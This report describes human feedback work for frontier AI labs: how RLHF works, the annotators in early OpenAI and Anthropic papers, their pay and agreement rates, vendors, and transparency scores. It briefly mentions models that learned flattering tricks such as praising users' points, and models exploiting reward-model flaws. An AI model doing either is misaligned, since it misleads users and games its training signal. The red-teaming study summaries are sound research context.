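# Who does human feedback work for frontier AI labs, and what the labs disclose about it

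## What human feedback work is and who employs the people who do it

In human feedback work, people are paid to write example answers for an AI model, compare or grade its answers, or try to make it give bad ones, so that its developer can use their judgements to train or test it. The largest buyers are the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of these workers work for outside firms, usually as independent contractors, and have no contract with a lab. The labs publish little about them.

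Labs need this work because of how they build language models. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows such a model continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to senators, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Labs turn the model into an assistant in a second stage, post-training, when they pay for human judgement.

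### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned this work into an industry. It trains a model to give answers that a second model predicts people will prefer. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three steps that later training methods built on. RLHF is now only one part of post-training, but the basic tasks are still easiest to understand in the order of those steps.

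First, people read a prompt, work out what the user probably wanted, and write the answer a good assistant would give. The lab trains the model to imitate these demonstrations.

Second, people compare two or more answers that the model gives to the same prompt and say which is better, often on a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the choice records only that it was clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternatives.

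From these choices the lab trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts about a 73% chance that a person will choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Here that is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

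Ranking several answers at once saves time, because someone who puts K answers in order has in effect compared every pair. That makes K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so 4 answers give 6 and 9 answers give 36. OpenAI's annotators ranked between 4 and 9 answers at a time, so a dataset can contain many times more comparisons than rankings. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent evidence, though. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (memorised its examples instead of learning the general pattern) after a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together.

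The third step needs no new human labels. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the model close to the version from the first step, because training too hard on an imperfect score will teach it to exploit the score's flaws. The judgements of a fairly small group therefore shape far more answers than the group reads. Labs can then repeat the second and third steps with new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

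### Other tasks that labs buy

A comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not why. In *Feeding the machine* (2025), Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field of The Verge describe models that learned superficial tricks from such data, such as telling users they had made an excellent point. Programming offers a clearer signal because code either runs or fails. Legal briefs have no such test, so labs pay professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade the answer.

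A rubric that OpenAI released with a medical benchmark shows how detailed rubrics can be. For a question about an unresponsive neighbour, the model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and start CPR, and the rubric has 16 more criteria. People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that one can take 10 hours or more. People in the data industry say labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, but they sell rubrics, so their figure may be unreliable.

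Labs now train models on longer tasks in simulated software, such as a copy of a food-delivery app or a company's sales system, where the model completes a job by clicking and typing. Someone has to decide what counts as success at each stage, because checking only the last step, such as whether an email was sent, would miss most of what can go wrong earlier. Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, lists building these environments among the services of the vendor Mercor, along with rubrics, model evaluation and the older RLHF tasks. Labs also buy expert solutions to problems that models still get wrong, and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the lab can fix the fault.

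The Verge and New York Magazine reported on Katya, a content marketer who lost her work to AI and then did several kinds of feedback work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) carries her story in Chinese. On her first project, several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then wrote the ideal answer to each and a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. On her second project, she graded real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

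AI models now do part of this judging. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale case, a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles, then uses similar principles to choose between pairs of answers. Those choices are used for RLHF. The attraction is price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's less than a cent. Models have replaced people most in writing ordinary demonstrations, which they now do better than most people can at scale. Whether they can replace people in comparisons is less settled. Academic experiments find that models' comparisons work about as well, but labs still buy human ones and treat them as a competitive advantage. One possible reason is that human choices are noisy but not very biased, while a model's are consistent and may share a bias. People still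 create the benchmarks, establish the correct answers and handle problems at the edge of what models can do. Both people and models can draft rubrics, so a reader can't tell from the word "rubric" in a lab's paper whether a person wrote it. Nobody outside the labs knows how the work is now divided between people and models.

### From lab to worker

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) places firms such as Scale AI and Mercor upstream of the labs, as it does chip makers and providers of computing power, though in a different position. These vendors recruit and manage workers on a lab's behalf. In Lambert's account of a purchase, the lab and vendor agree on a long instruction document full of corner cases, and the data then arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract of about $500,000. The lab often throws away a good part of the early batches. Comparisons are most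 useful when they concern answers from the current model or a close relative, so a lab that trains a new model has reason to buy again.

Vendors tend to deal with workers under another name. Scale has run a platform called Remotasks, Labelbox has Alignerr, and Surge AI has Data Annotation Tech, also called DataAnnotation. These ties can be hard to see from outside. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* treats Surge's ownership of DataAnnotation as speculation, while Dzieza and Field report it as fact. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Surge and DataAnnotation as two separate platforms. Anyone who adds up workers by platform could easily count the same people twice.

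There can also be more firms between a lab and a worker. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor, then a young staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers, so a lab's work passed through two firms before it reached an engineer. Mercor later cut out Scale and sold directly to labs. A LinkedIn advertisement from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles led Katya to Mercor, which was working for a customer she could not identify. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, says that "complex webs of contractors" employ the people in the United States who do data work for big technology companies.

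The vendors' money comes from very few customers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on, and the company pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the main clients. Labs buy from several vendors at once and can leave quickly. When Meta took a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, rival labs moved their orders elsewhere, though some later came back.

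The vendor sees the most of the arrangement because it deals with the lab and pays the workers, while the lab and the workers each see mostly the vendor. A lab can still see a great deal of the work while having little to do with employing the workers. The clearest documented case is *SAM 3* (2025), a paper on Meta's model for picking out objects in images, which involved image labelling and no RLHF. Meta's researchers checked the annotators' output, met the vendor every week and kept a spreadsheet of rulings on ambiguous cases. On pay, the paper records only that the vendor set an hourly wage. Anthropic describes a similar division of responsibility for its language models. Its document on Claude 3, as quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), describes outside platforms as "responsible for engaging and managing data workers".

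The workers often know the least about who the client is and what the work is for. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client" and never explained the project's purpose. Privacy International, drawing on an earlier investigation by The Verge, describes Kenyan workers on Remotasks who did not know that Scale owned the platform, and whose projects had code names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". Outsiders can't fully rely on vendors' client lists either, since Lambert reports that some vendors have advertised customers they never worked for.

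A lab can also run its own team of annotators, but there is little public evidence about such teams. *Labs Internalize Data Operations*, from the investor research site Sacra, argues that Anthropic is taking control of its data work and cites a job there covering data strategy and vendor management. That job does not show that Anthropic employs its own annotators. Sacra's *Human Data Vendors as Infrastructure* goes further and says that labs keep internal teams for repetitive, continuous work and go outside for a second opinion or for groups of people they cannot reach. That account draws on an interview with an executive of Prolific, which sells this outside service. It may well be right, but it gives no indication of how large the internal teams are.

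### Names for the role, and work that resembles it

The people who do this work have no standard job title. OpenAI's researchers wrote "labelers", and Anthropic's early papers use "crowdworkers". Anthropic's public notice on how it trains Claude uses "human reviewers", but its Claude 3 document uses "data workers". Google's contractors include "raters", a title originally used for people who judge search results. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls the professionals among them "trainers", and vendors favor "experts". "Assessor", "tutor" and "AI trainer" are also in use. Searching a lab's documents for any one of these words will miss passages that use another. This report uses "annotator" for all of them.

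Press figures for human feedback workers often include content moderators and image labellers. Content moderators decide whether something a user posted may stay on a platform. Image labellers mark objects in pictures, for example by drawing boxes round stop signs so that a driverless car can learn to recognise them. Neither job involves judging how a language model behaves, although the same vendors sell several kinds of work and the same person may move between them. The 97 workers in Nairobi who wrote to President Biden about their conditions in May 2024 included data labellers and content moderators, and their letter described violent material and the training of ChatGPT together. Work with violent material counts as human feedback if it involves labelling text so that a chatbot learns to refuse violent requests, but not if it involves removing videos from a social network.

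The overlap matters most for headcounts. Dzieza and Field credit Scale with "hundreds of thousands of people", but these people labelled data for self-driving cars and online shops as well as for chatbots, so the total does not show how many ever judged a chatbot's answer.

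## What the labs' research papers reported from 2020 to 2023

Labs published their fullest accounts of their annotators in research papers from the early years of RLHF for language models. Researchers had to explain a new method, and the annotators were part of it, so the papers describe details such as how the lab chose a team and how often its members agreed. Labs have disclosed less since, so these papers are still the best source on how a feedback project ran, though the projects they describe are over.

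### The InstructGPT annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the vendor Scale AI. The contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the model's answers and carried out the main evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so they could talk with the contractors often, and describe them as doing the task full-time. The researchers trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They also thanked the contractors by name at the end of the paper, in a list of 40 entries that includes one name twice.

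Candidates first took a screening test with four parts:

1. **Flagging sensitive text.** The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers for anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material. They then measured how often a candidate's labels matched theirs.
2. **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
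3. **Writing replies to sensitive prompts.** Candidates answered a few prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7.
4. **Assessing their own range.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used the question about cultural groups instead. The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement for flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, then made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results. The flagging, ranking and writing tests all measured candidates against the researchers' own judgement, so someone who disagreed with OpenAI's staff about what was offensive was less likely to get the job and therefore less likely to influence the model.

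To test whether InstructGPT pleased only the people who had trained it, OpenAI's researchers hired a separate group of annotators from the same vendors, gave them no screening test and kept their work out of the training data. These held-out annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model OpenAI had built it from, about as often as the training team did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (plus or minus 1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (plus or minus 1.5) for the screened training team. Screening doesn't seem to have made annotators more consistent with each other, though OpenAI had designed it to find people who agreed with the researchers and handled sensitive material well.

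Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed through OpenAI's hiring process, so we can infer little about people OpenAI would not have hired.

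Annotators also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the training set of demonstrations, because customers of the older models seldom typed the kind of instruction the researchers needed. Some of these prompts were variations on one instruction, so there were fewer distinct tasks. Most prompts for the rankings came from customers. Each of the 33,207 training prompts had 4 to 9 answers to rank, which produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties. Usually only one annotator judged each comparison, because paying for more opinions cost too much.

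The instructions to annotators changed during the project. When producing training data, annotators had to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so they graded the model by a different standard from the one used to train it. For borderline cases in these evaluations, they were told to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

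OpenAI told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and its researchers suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

OpenAI also sent its annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. The paper's percentages correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of several other countries. About three-quarters were under 35, and 17 had a degree. The main text describes the annotators as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, which seems to overlook Bangladesh. With so few replies, each person accounts for about five percentage points, and those who didn't reply may have been different. Seventeen of the 19 agreed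 that their pay was fair, and two were neutral. That is somewhat encouraging, but they were answering the people who had hired them, and Ouyang and colleagues gave no pay rate for readers to compare with other wages.

Ouyang and colleagues were more open about whose preferences the model had learned. The annotators' preferences came first, but the researchers had written the instructions and settled the edge cases, so they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Customers also had an influence, because they wrote most of the prompts used to generate the answers that annotators ranked. These customers weren't typical users, because OpenAI had picked most of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they called their team of contractors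 "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect.

### What 73% agreement means

Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. To see what it implies about a single annotator, suppose that every comparison has one "right" answer, meaning the one that annotators tend to converge on, and that each annotator picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree if both pick it, which has probability p², or if both miss it, which has probability (1 − p)². So:

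p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This rearranges to 2p² − 2p + 0.27 = 0, so p = (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 0.84. (The other solution, 0.16, would mean that annotators usually picked the wrong answer.) On this model, about one choice in six is a mistake. Since most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one annotator, most of those mistakes would have gone straight into the training data.

The calculation assumes that a shared right answer exists, that all annotators are equally good, that all comparisons are equally hard, and that annotators make mistakes independently of one another. None of these assumptions is quite true. For example, if annotators share a bias toward long answers, they will agree more often without being more accurate.

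In a very different model that also fits the figure, 46% of comparisons are so easy that everyone agrees, and the other 54% are pure matters of taste, on which people effectively choose at random. Agreement is then 0.46 + 0.54/2, which is again 0.73. Paying several people to judge each comparison can improve a lab's data if there is a shared answer, but not if the disagreement is all taste.

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators compare summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. Where enough annotators had judged the same comparison to take the majority choice of three, a single annotator's choice matched the researchers' 72% of the time, and the majority choice matched it 77% of the time.

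The shared-answer model predicts almost exactly this, while the coin-toss model predicts no improvement. At 72% agreement, p is 0.83 for both annotators and researchers, so a majority of three annotators is right about 92% of the time and should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. At least for summaries, then, much of the disagreement looks like error that more annotators could correct. This may be less true of InstructGPT, whose annotators judged a far wider range of requests, some on controversial topics.

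### Close supervision at OpenAI, a free hand at Anthropic

In an earlier study, annotators had liked the summaries a model learned to write, but the researchers had found them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore supervised their own annotators closely. They defined a good summary as one that they themselves judged to be good, and set about teaching annotators to judge summaries the same way.

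The researchers recruited annotators from Upwork, Scale and another labelling firm, Lionbridge. New annotators did paid practice comparisons, sometimes with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After the practice stage, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities, and then rated their preference on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare people's choices. The researchers also held office hours and occasional video calls, and they fired the lowest performers.

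On one subset of the data, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, although the margins of error overlap. When researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement reached about 95%. It isn't clear that selecting annotators improved the model, because the reward model got no better when the researchers removed data from annotators with poorer agreement.

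The paper's acknowledgments list 36 contractors by name. Six of those names also appear in InstructGPT's list two years later, so OpenAI probably kept some contractors from one project to the next.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. They began with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "master" qualification. About 20 of these workers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations with the model and chose whom to keep working with based on the sophistication and variety of those conversations. They later vetted workers from Upwork in a similar way. They hoped that people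 who wrote well would also judge well, and that a large, varied dataset would be as good value as a smaller one with more checks.

These annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, on a sample of about 320 comparisons. At that rate, p in the formula above falls to about 0.75. Anthropic had not told the annotators what a right answer was, and the assumption that one existed is weakest here, so it would be unfair to call them careless. But some of their choices were plainly mistakes. They often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, even though the researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful".

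Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on these noisy choices, still agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators themselves did. A model that learns from many people's choices can average out some of their errors, much as taking the majority choice of three people does.

The labs also differed in how they handled hesitant choices. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the annotator marked the weakest available preference. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence choices were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping.

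DeepMind asked annotators more specific questions. For its chatbot Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues (2022) asked them whether an answer had broken particular rules, such as bans on threatening statements and on offering financial advice. The example comes from Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which interprets OpenAI's annotators as extensions of the researchers' judgement and Anthropic's and DeepMind's as sources of independent evidence.

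*LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an earlier chatbot, lists 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers who held conversations for the project, and 116 participants who labelled answers for safety. Some volunteers took part more than once, and the demographic figures count them each time because Google had removed identifying details to protect their privacy. The number of different people is therefore lower than the total, and readers cannot work it out from the paper.

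### Pay, and who did most of the work

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is the most informative paper on pay. The researchers hired 324 people in the United States to attack Anthropic's models and instructed them to get the model "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn, the workers saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. As in Bai and colleagues' project, nobody defined "harmful" for them.

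On MTurk, Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The researchers found that people could finish at least two sets an hour, earning at least $15 to $19, when California's minimum wage was $15. Anyone who took an hour to finish a set would have earned only $7.50 to $9.50 an hour. On Upwork, Anthropic paid $20 an hour regardless of how many conversations people finished.

Paying by the set also affected the data. Some people repeatedly asked the model for an insulting term that began with a particular letter and referred to a particular group, changing only the letter and the group. This was a sensible way to earn money at a piece rate, but it produced poor attacks. Bai and colleagues likewise found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. MTurk workers were much faster, though, and produced about 80% of the study's data.

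About 50 of the 324 red-teamers made about 80% of the attacks, so the full headcount greatly overstates how many people shaped the data. The 324 also can't simply be added to the annotators in the helpful-and-harmless paper, because the two papers describe overlapping work. The red-teaming choices helped train the models that Bai and colleagues describe.

Only 115 of Anthropic's red-teamers answered a demographic survey. Of these, 94 were white, one was Hispanic, and 74 (64%) had at least a college degree, compared with 33% of the US population. By contrast, about half of OpenAI's annotators described themselves as Southeast Asian in the InstructGPT survey. Anthropic's survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether people from different backgrounds attacked or judged the model differently.

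Attacks were hard to judge. Three other annotators reviewed each of 1,000 conversations and rated how well the attack had worked. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Judging some attacks also required expertise that the annotators may not have had. For example, someone who asks for instructions to build a bomb can't tell whether the answer is dangerous without knowing something about explosives.

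Ganguli and colleagues took some steps to protect annotators' wellbeing. They warned them about upsetting content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers, who had to read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it. The researchers recruited reviewers only from Upwork and put them in a shared Slack channel, because content moderation specialists had advised that a sense of community helps. In an optional survey after ten tasks, reviewers generally reported low levels of negative emotion, and some called the work fun. People who hated the work had probably stopped before then or never started, so the survey may understate how hard it was.

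| Paper | People and output | Source of workers | Selection | Pay | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (OpenAI, 2020) | 36 people thanked by name; 64,832 comparisons | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | Speed and agreement with researchers | Hourly wage | Pick the better summary, giving most weight to whether it represents the post well |
| Ouyang and colleagues (OpenAI, 2022) | About 40 people; rankings for 33,207 training prompts | Upwork, Scale | Four-part screening test | No rate given; 17 of 19 respondents called it fair | Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness and harmlessness first in evaluation |
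| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic, 2022) | About 20 people produced about 80% of the data; about 162,000 comparisons in all | MTurk, Upwork | Spot checks of writing | Raised when slow models held people up | Use your own sense of "helpful" and "harmful" |
| Ganguli and colleagues (Anthropic, 2022) | 324 people; 38,961 attacks | MTurk (307), Upwork (17) | US-based workers | $7.50–$9.50 per five conversations on MTurk; $20 an hour on Upwork | Make the model behave badly and pick the more harmful answer |

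These papers are strong evidence about method, because the researchers ran the projects themselves and published unflattering figures, such as Anthropic's 63%. They are much weaker evidence about the workforce behind a commercial model. Customers were already using InstructGPT models when the paper came out, but a team of 40 for one early model gives no basis for estimating how many people worked on its successors.

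The papers disclose even less about vendors. Anthropic could report exact pay rates for red-teaming because it hired on open marketplaces and set the rates itself. Scale supplied annotators for both OpenAI projects. The researchers talked to these annotators in a chat room and saw their work every day, but neither paper explains what Scale charged, how much of that reached the annotators or how Scale managed them.

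## What system cards say now and how they score

The system card is the closest equivalent to those early papers for a current model. In September 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The card is more than 200 pages long and has two sentences about annotators. In the first, Anthropic writes that workers from "data work platforms" help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In the second, it promises to use only platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation", are committed to safe workplaces wherever they operate, and follow its wellness standards for crowd workers.

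These two sentences confirm that people still compare Claude's answers, check them for safety and attack the model, and that Anthropic finds these workers through outside firms. Anthropic does not name the firms or the countries, or give the number of workers, their pay or their instructions. It describes its models in general, so a reader can't tell how much of this work went into Fable 5.1.

The list of tasks may be incomplete too. Labs now pay people to write rubrics, solve expert problems and build simulated software, but the list includes none of this work. Anthropic may buy little of it, or may not consider a lawyer paid a professional rate a "crowd worker".

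### Changes in the wording since 2025

Anthropic now discloses less about annotators in the rest of the card. In 2025, it included "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" in its list of training data for Claude 4. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reproduces the passage. In the 2026 card, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, "public and private datasets" and synthetic data from other models. Annotators' work may well come under "private datasets", but the passage on training data no longer mentions that Anthropic paid people to make any of it. The next paragraph, on post-training, describes the goal of an assistant that follows the values in Claude's published constitution, but does not mention who or what judged the answers.

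The reference to the wellness standards has also become vaguer. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic wrote that the standards were in its Inbound Services Agreement, which anyone can read on its website. In the 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that they are "detailed in our procurement contracts", without naming the contracts.

Anthropic has since released a newer model, and its card probably has much the same wording. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's long review of that card, found no meaningful differences between its training summary and earlier ones. But Mowshowitz was looking for news about the model and could easily have missed a change of a few words.

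Anthropic does report how many people take part in a test. The newer card, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, describes an exercise about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model's help. Readers need the number of participants to judge this result. But Anthropic can leave out the number of annotators who worked on a model without weakening any claim in the card, because readers don't need it to understand the benchmark scores.

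The Fable 5.1 card also has 27 pages on the model's possible welfare, but on the welfare of the people who worked on the model, Anthropic makes a general commitment and refers the reader to its contracts. Some imbalance is natural because a system card is a document about a model.

OpenAI was briefer than Anthropic in its 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini. It said its training data included "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The phrase doesn't distinguish between customers, annotators and OpenAI's own staff. It also doesn't specify whether the trainers wrote answers, compared them or did something else, or whether they worked for OpenAI or a vendor.

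### What Anthropic's contract asks of vendors

Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), the contract it named in 2025, gives more detail about the arrangement than either card. The agreement is a standard form for companies that sell services to Anthropic. Under its clause on crowd work, a vendor "will comply with the minimum expectations and consider implementing best practices" in Anthropic's wellbeing standards, which are a separate document.

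The contract therefore requires vendors to meet the minimum expectations, but they only have to consider the best practices and can decide against them. How much a protection is worth to a worker depends on whether it is a minimum expectation or a best practice, and the contract itself doesn't list either. Anthropic's system card simply describes platforms as "following" the standards, which makes them sound more binding than they are.

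The minimum expectations have some force, because Anthropic may end the contract immediately if a vendor breaks this clause. It may also end the contract without giving a reason, so a vendor that depends on Anthropic's business has a strong incentive to keep it happy. But breaches are hard to detect. Vendors must keep accurate records and make a good-faith effort to answer Anthropic's due diligence questions, so Anthropic could ask about wages or hours. However, the clause on records and audits gives it an express right to examine only the deliverables, which here means the data. The workers, who would be the first to know about a problem, are not parties to the contract.

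Under Anthropic's contract, the vendor decides what workers earn, within the limits of the law, and "any stated rates for Services provided are not wage rates". The hourly rate Anthropic pays a vendor therefore doesn't determine how much the worker receives. The standard form sets no minimum pay, though Anthropic could set one in the order for a particular project. Stanford CRFM's scorers looked at the Claude 4 card, the contract and a further linked document, and found "significant information" about protections but none about compensation. The public has no figure against which to check Anthropic's promise of "fair and ethical" pay.

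Other clauses distance Anthropic from the workers. The vendor staffs the project, instructs the workers and manages them. If a worker claims that Anthropic is also their employer, the vendor must defend Anthropic and cover the cost. Anthropic's Claude 3 document had described the platforms as responsible for engaging and managing workers, and this contract makes that division a legal obligation.

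The contract also bars either side from making public statements about it without the other's written approval, and the vendor "may not identify Anthropic as a customer". The quoted sentence also mentions marketing, so it may forbid only advertising the connection. A cautious vendor would probably read it broadly and avoid naming the client to workers, which may be one reason people like Katya hear only about "the client".

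### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

System cards are hard to compare because each company chooses its own topics. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores every company on the same 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition, was published in December 2025 and covered 13 companies. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group averaging 36.

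Three of the 100 questions are about people who make data for the model. The table shows what a company must disclose to earn each point and how the two labs with the best-known chatbots responded.

| Question | What earns the point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | The five largest sources of new human-made data, such as an internal team or a vendor | 0: mentions internal teams and outside vendors, names none | 0: not disclosed |
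| Instructions | The instructions the company gives to each source | 0: past papers contain instructions, but they may be out of date | 0: not disclosed |
| Labour practices | For each source: pay, any country with at least 25% of the workers, and protections; or an admission that the company doesn't know | 0: describes protections, gives no pay | 0: not disclosed |

Anthropic and OpenAI both scored zero on all three questions. Anthropic gave part of the answer on labour practices and explained why it would not name its sources, while OpenAI left all three answers blank. The index gives no partial credit, so a company with published wellbeing standards gets the same score as one that discloses nothing.

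In its answer about sources, Anthropic also told the scorers that it gets human-made data from "internal data generation teams" as well as outside vendors. This is missing from its system card. The answer is better evidence that Anthropic has its own annotators than the job advertisement Sacra relied on, but it doesn't show how many people are on those teams or whether making data is their whole job.

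The question on labour practices can be answered in two sentences, as Stanford CRFM shows with a model answer about an invented company. The company pays an internal team in the United States $20 an hour to work with data that needs no special protections. It also uses one vendor in Kenya, which pays workers 15,000 shillings a month, and the answer specifies how the vendor protects them from toxic content. Anthropic's passage on crowd workers is also two sentences long, so lack of space can't explain what it leaves out.

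A company can also earn this point by disclosing that it is not aware of the labour practices behind its data. Such a disclosure would be useful, even though giving a point for it sounds like rewarding negligence. If a lab admitted that it did not know what its annotators earned, customers and regulators could ask why, and they would have reason to doubt any promise of fair pay. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made such a disclosure.

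A company could score perfectly on the three questions and still leave large gaps in its disclosure. None of the questions covers the number of annotators. The 25% rule also lets a company with a scattered workforce say very little about location. At most four countries can reach the threshold, and a company with workers spread evenly across five would have none to name.

### Comparing the three editions

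The FMTI's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The scores changed partly because companies disclosed more and then less, and partly because Wan and colleagues changed the test. They found cases in which a company withheld a fact it had disclosed the year before.

In 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index assessed 10 companies from public information and found all of them opaque about data labour. In 2024, it kept the same questions but asked companies to submit reports, and they could earn points for facts first published in those reports. Fourteen companies took part. Much of the new information concerned human labour, but several companies disclosed that they used no human labour to create training data. Those disclosures may have been true, but they gave no information about annotators at the companies that did use them.

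Under the 2025 definitions, a developer that trains its model on preference data from an existing public dataset counts as using a public dataset, not as having people create data, even if someone else paid annotators to make the comparisons.

In 2025, the researchers rewrote many questions, made several harder, and folded the old section on data labour into a broader one on how companies acquire data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers compiled the initial reports for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, from public documents. Anthropic had written its own the year before. OpenAI did submit a report in 2025, so OpenAI itself left the three human-data questions blank.

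The mix of companies also changed, with DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) new to the index. The average for all thirteen companies was 40.69, but without these four it would have been about 49. The newcomers account for roughly half of the apparent fall from 58, though five of the 2024 companies had also dropped out. The declines at individual companies are better evidence of growing secrecy. Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, while OpenAI lost 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. But these declines reflect changes in the questions as well as in openness, and an overall score doesn't show how a company did on human data.

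### How academic papers compare

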